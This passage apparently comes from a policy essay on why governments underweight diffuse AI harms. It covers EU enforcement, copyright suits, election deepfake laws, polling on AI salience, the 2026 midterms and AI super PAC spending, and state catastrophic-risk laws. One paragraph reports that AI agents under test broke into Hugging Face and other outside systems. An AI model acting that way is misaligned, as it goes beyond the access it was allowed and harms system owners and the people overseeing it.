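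The Digital Services Act comes closer to addressing the cumulative harm, because it requires platforms to consider the combined effects of their services. But enforcement so far has tended to involve specific features. In 2024 the European Commission opened a case over a TikTok scheme that rewarded people for watching videos, focusing on addiction and children. TikTok withdrew the scheme from the EU. The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. Officials can easily describe each of these faults and tell the company how to correct it, but it would be much harder to order a company to stop making public debate worse.

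Kommerskollegium compares AI rules to the early regulation of chemicals, when European laws dealt with one substance at a time. Legislators later adopted a broader system that considers people's repeated exposure to many chemicals. The comparison is encouraging, but chemists can measure a substance in the blood, as they did with lead, while researchers have no similar test for how much AI has damaged a population's knowledge. Instead of new legislation, Kommerskollegium recommends that regulators define these risks more clearly under existing law and get better access to companies' data.

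### Publishers and candidates

A few people and companies lose enough from the same changes to act. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. In September 2025 Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google, claiming that AI summaries were taking its readers and revenue. A company can cite its lost income in court, and a copyright has an owner who can sue.

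Such lawsuits can produce large payments. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The judge had ruled that training AI on lawfully acquired books was legal, but that keeping pirated copies was not. The settlement was over how the company got the books, so it doesn't establish that AI companies must pay for the knowledge they use.

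Publishers' interests also differ from the public's. A payment from an AI company may keep a newspaper in business, which helps its readers, but a copyright claim doesn't make a chatbot's answers more accurate. Copyright protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it. Volunteers who write for Wikipedia or Stack Overflow publish under licenses that let others reuse their work, so they have much less to bargain with than publishers do. In 2024 the company that owns Stack Overflow agreed to supply the site's data to OpenAI, but the people who had written the answers had no comparable deal to make.

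Political candidates have turned to legislatures more than to courts. Over half of US states now restrict deceptive AI-generated campaign material or require a disclaimer on it, according to LawAI. A fake video of a candidate has an obvious victim and a deadline on election day, and the legislators who consider the problem run for office themselves. States' early laws on AI-generated content focused on politics and pornography, LawAI notes. European legislators showed a similar preference in June 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes how members voted in one package to make the act easier for companies to comply with and to ban "nudifier" apps.

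Voters as well as candidates benefit from stopping fakes that impersonate candidates, so election laws against them protect some shared knowledge, but only a small part of it. For example, a chatbot that gives thousands of people a slightly wrong account of a tax proposal doesn't impersonate anyone, and candidates may not notice the error.

Federal courts have blocked even these laws in Hawaii and California on First Amendment grounds, because they were broad enough to discourage parody and satire. Legislators acted quickly for identifiable victims, so the weak result in those two states reflects legal limits rather than a lack of political interest. The slow decline of shared knowledge has no identifiable victims, and legislators also lack the legal authority to address it.

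### Restraint and its limits

Many people have good reasons for thinking governments should stay out of this area. Officials who decide what counts as misinformation can use that power against their critics. Experts are sometimes wrong, and a rule that punishes departures from current expert opinion would slow the correction of errors. LawAI adds that strict rules could make AI models so cautious that they refuse to discuss difficult subjects, which would make them worse teachers and research assistants. A legislature that rejects a ban on false AI statements for these reasons isn't underweighting the harm.

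The argument is weaker against measures that don't require officials to judge what is true. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves as chatbots applies whether or not their answers are accurate. Giving researchers access to platform data would help settle whether the harm is large, and measuring how much people contribute to public forums would help test the model of knowledge collapse. Even these measures can raise free-speech objections, since a mandatory label forces a company to say something, but they give officials far less control over opinion.

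Governments can also pay directly for shared knowledge, such as reference works, local reporting or archives of solved technical problems. This fits the model, in which better pooling of human knowledge always helps, and Kallel and El Louadi consider this approach much more promising than limiting AI's accuracy. Everyone would share the benefits and the cost, which makes this majoritarian politics in Wilson's terms.

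But choosing what to fund can provoke the same arguments as choosing what to ban. In July 2025 Congress canceled $1.1 billion for public broadcasting after President Trump accused the broadcasters of political bias. Legislators may find it easier to agree to fund weather records and economic statistics, which people in both parties use. However, paid staff already maintain those sources, and AI seems to be doing more damage to sites that depend on volunteers and visitors.

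## Polls, elections and lobbying

Someone who is going to vote anyway can take one more issue into account with little extra effort. Elections might therefore give victims of diffuse harms the influence that organized victims get from lobbying, since 100 million people who lose $10 each have far more votes than 100 firms. But this works only if the issue's salience, or its weight in people's choice of candidate, is high enough to change how some of them vote.

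### Opinion and salience

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, the political scientist Andrew Hall (2026) wrote in May that Americans in both parties support regulating AI in general, but that Democrats want considerably more economic intervention than Republicans when pollsters ask about specifics. After the November 2026 midterms, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

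But very few people call AI their most important issue. In an open-ended Fox News question in April 2026, at most 1% named AI, by Hall's calculation. In October, 3% of voters in an NBC News poll chose AI data centers, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). In Cygnal's post-election poll, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. By contrast, Sanders and Catalini (2026) report in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* that about eight in ten registered voters wanted Congress to make the cost of living one of its highest priorities, and about seven in ten said the same of ending the war with Iran.

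Yet 56% of voters told exit pollsters that AI data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). These results can all be correct, because the questions differ. Suppose that 100 voters all care most about prices, and 56 of them also care a lot about data centers. None would name data centers if asked for their single most important issue, but 56 would say they care a lot about data centers if asked about each issue separately.

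Neither kind of question shows whether an issue changed anyone's vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in its exit polls opposed a new data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. According to Reason, Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, although that may be because Republican candidates had turned against data centers too. The exit polls are also a poor guide to diffuse harms, since a data center is about the most visible thing AI companies build.

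If people support a rule but don't base their votes on it, a legislator can oppose it without losing those votes, which makes it easier for lobbyists to influence the legislator. Social media may be an example. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes a column in which the journalist Casey Newton argues that years of public debate after 2016 produced no meaningful regulation from Congress and left the matter mainly to judges and juries.

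A minor issue can still gain influence by becoming part of a major one. Reason points out that voters' main worry about data centers is the price of electricity, and that the cost of living was the top concern in the same NBC poll. Higher electricity bills are a diffuse harm that fits more easily into an argument about prices than the declining reliability of online information would.

### When anxiety becomes backlash

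Hall, Feigenbaum's co-author on the study of House votes on trade, argues in the May essay that Americans are anxious about AI but that no backlash has begun, defining backlash as negative opinions combined with concrete demands for punitive policies. State bills over the previous three years mostly dealt with specific problems such as child safety and AI in schools. Bills about work mainly limited how employers monitor workers or automate decisions about them.

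Hall predicts that a backlash will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public has a clear story that AI is to blame. The prediction relies on research about presidential elections. In recent estimates, the president's party loses about one point of vote share when unemployment rises by one point. A two-point rise before 2028 could therefore lower the Republican vote share by about two points, which would have been enough to defeat Donald Trump in 2024.

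The estimates come from election data, but the threshold is conjecture. Hall calls it arbitrary, and the same estimates could justify a lower one. If the tariffs' gain of less than a point decided Wisconsin and Michigan in 2024, as Autor, Beck and colleagues estimate, a one-point rise in unemployment might change the result of a close election. Hall also acknowledges that the estimates come mostly from periods when jobs and economic output fell together, but AI might destroy jobs during a boom. Losing an election also isn't a backlash in Hall's sense, since voters can punish a president for high unemployment without demanding any policy on AI.

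Much harm could also occur below the threshold, because even severe job losses among young workers might not raise national unemployment by two points. People who gave up looking for a job wouldn't count as unemployed. Hall cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which economists expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030 even if AI advances rapidly, but a larger fall over time in the share of people who work or look for work.

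However, job losses can also influence many people who keep their jobs. The economist George Stigler observed in 1973 that far more votes shift in an economic downturn than people lose their jobs. Hall explains this with a finding by Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg that people judge the national economy more by how people like themselves are doing, including neighbors and friends, than by official statistics. Parents whose adult children can't find a first job could therefore give political support to people who were never hired. These parents wouldn't need the kind of proof that Trade Adjustment Assistance required, but they could also blame AI for a weak job market that it didn't cause.

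Scattered job losses may even shift more votes than concentrated ones, because more people will know a victim. Suppose that AI costs 2% of workers their jobs, and that everyone knows 50 workers. If the losses fall at random, about 64% of people will know at least one victim. If they all fall in one tenth of the country, nearly everyone there will know a victim but few people elsewhere will, so the national figure will be only about 10%. However, people in the first case will know one victim on average, while people in the hard-hit places will know ten. Spreading the losses would therefore shift more votes only if the first victim someone knows affects their vote more than later ones do.

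Hall's claim that there is no backlash has become partly outdated since May. The local votes against data centers in November included outright bans, although researchers had not found that AI was causing mass unemployment. Hall had anticipated this objection, citing the writer Matthew Yglesias's argument that people oppose data centers mainly because they don't want large construction projects nearby. That argument can explain votes in towns with a planned project better than it can explain statewide opposition.

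### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, and flipped more than 40 House seats. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes their victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI played a role but decided votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. Hashim's view seems more likely, given the polls and voters' many other reasons to reject Republicans, including prices, corruption and the war.

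Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose were AI "boosters", which seems to favor the first view. But this is weak evidence unless boosters were less common among the Republicans who kept their seats.

Super PACs focused on AI had reported spending $72.3 million by November 6, according to Gage. These groups can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Groups favoring stricter rules or opposing the industry spent $44.4 million of the total, and groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million, although Olson's reasoning would predict that the industry would spend more than its critics. These figures are incomplete. In the South Carolina Senate race, for instance, official records show $3.2 million from the main industry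 network, while press reports put it at $4.8 million. The network finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent.

| Groups | Main funders | Results |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future** (industry) | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman | Lost all three competitive races it chose; won mostly in safe seats |
| **Public First** (AI safety) | Anthropic and some of its staff | Four Democrats won; four of five Republicans lost |
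| **Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together** (against the industry) | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

Gage counts 11 defeats among the last two groups' targets, but this counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten defeated candidates were Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

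Party seems to explain how candidates backed by Public First and the AI industry fared better than the candidates' positions on AI do. Public First backed candidates of both parties for the same reason, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost. The industry's candidates followed the same pattern. All three who lost competitive races were Republicans, including Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes Graham as the industry groups' largest general-election investment.

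Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, so much of the campaign for stricter AI safety rules depended on a company that the rules would regulate rather than on millions of worried citizens. This fits Olson's theory, in which a group member with a large enough stake may pay for something that benefits everyone. Anthropic may sincerely fear the dangers of advanced AI, and it may also gain if the rules burden its competitors more than itself. Either way, people who worry about harms that matter less to Anthropic can't count on similar help.

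The election may affect policy even if AI didn't decide it. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's groups now that the candidates those groups backed have lost. Legislators act on what they believe about voters, and a mistaken belief about why someone lost could influence them as much as a correct one.

### Laws on catastrophic risk

Some governments have already passed laws to prevent AI catastrophes that have not happened, which is surprising if governments neglect diffuse harms. If there is one chance in 1,000 each year that someone uses AI to kill 100,000 Americans, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, and an average American's annual risk is about one in 3.4 million. There are also no victims yet who could testify about such an attack.

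California and New York nevertheless enacted laws on this kind of risk in 2025. Brennen explains that the laws require developers of frontier models to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious safety incidents to regulators. Illinois followed in 2026 and added yearly outside audits. Connecticut adopted only one part of this approach, protection for employees who report problems.

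Committed legislators explain the 2025 laws better than voters' demands do, since a survey in January 2026 still ranked AI outside Americans' top 20 issues. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote California's law, and Assemblyman Alex Bores co-sponsored New York's. This is the entrepreneurial politics that Wilson described, and it carries risks for the legislator. When Bores ran for Congress, outside groups spent over $15 million for and against him in the primary, according to Barrientos in *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms*.

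The laws also require relatively little of companies, mainly plans, assessments and reports. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill by Wiener that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed the milder bill, which Anthropic had endorsed. The risk was equally diffuse both times, so the burden on companies more likely explains the different outcomes. Regulation is also easier because most leading American AI developers have their headquarters in California, so one state can regulate them without waiting for Congress.

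The victims of an AI catastrophe are unknown and mostly in the future, but the event would be sudden, visible and perhaps traceable to one of a few companies, unlike a gradual decline in hiring or in reliable information. Legislators can also define such an event, as California did by setting thresholds for deaths and damage from a single incident. Laws on catastrophic risk are therefore good evidence that politicians will sometimes act on a widely shared risk, but weaker evidence that they will act on small losses that build up slowly.

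Congress had enacted no comparable law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

| Proposal | Distinctive features |
|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (revised) | No binding federal safety standards |
| **MONITOR Act** | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
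| **SAFE AI Act** (draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for some unintended actions by their models |

None would override stronger state laws. Hashim predicts that a bill tougher than the FRONTIER Act will pass in early 2027, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

Break-ins by AI agents in 2026 might have prompted some of this activity. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models had entered outside systems during tests.

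These incidents had many features of a focusing event, including a sudden breach and well-known companies to blame. However, they came too late to explain the state laws, since even Illinois's legislature had passed its bill by early July. They may have strengthened the federal proposals, but the election may have too, and Hashim's prediction rests mainly on the election results. The clearest response came from California, which sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times. Like other responses to concentrated harm, the lawsuit concerns a particular event and a known company. It doesn't show that the break-ins made legislators more willing to prevent catastrophes in general.

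### Late and blunt responses

Governments may eventually respond strongly to a diffuse harm, but late and with a policy that doesn't fit it well. The 2018 tariffs came late and did not restore jobs, and restrictions on data centers could be just as poorly targeted. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned expansion of US data center capacity. Moratoria on that scale would be a strong response, but they would not help graduates find work or correct chatbots' errors.

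Voters may be directing a general unease about AI at data centers, the part of it they can see. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in a webinar that Mills covered that voters were not angry about one specific thing but felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control." Participants in Cygnal's focus groups called data centers "soulless" places where nobody works, and some wondered whether the centers would expand surveillance. The law professor Nathaniel Persily agreed that broader fears about AI affect how people see data centers, but cautioned against dismissing complaints about electricity and water as irrational.

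If AI causes large job losses, Hall expects voters to demand bans on AI in particular industries, a right for workers to refuse automation and far higher taxes on AI companies. This is speculation, and someone would have to lead the campaign for these measures. An analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* suggests watching for a politician who comes to dominate a party through the issue of AI, as Trump did with trade.

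A strong policy adopted late can prevent less harm than a weak one adopted early. Suppose a harm costs $1 billion a year. Over 20 years, a policy that halves it after two years will prevent $9 billion of damage, while one that ends it completely after 17 years will prevent only $3 billion. A harm that eventually prompts a drastic policy can therefore still be underweighted for most of its history.

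A late response can still be well targeted. Governments began removing lead from gasoline decades late, but by then scientists had identified the cause of the harm, and the policy dealt with it. With trade, by contrast, many voters were angry at China before anyone had found a good way to help the workers who were harmed.

Hall wants AI companies and governments to prepare in a similar way, by measuring AI's effects on jobs and testing possible policies before a crisis. Companies could also commit in advance to share profits and compensate displaced workers if unemployment passes a set level. They might agree to this more readily than to an immediate tax, especially if they doubt unemployment will reach that level. But a trigger based on national unemployment would miss many young people who never get hired. A trigger based on hiring in occupations exposed to AI would reflect their losses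 better, but it would require detailed data that the main government surveys lack.
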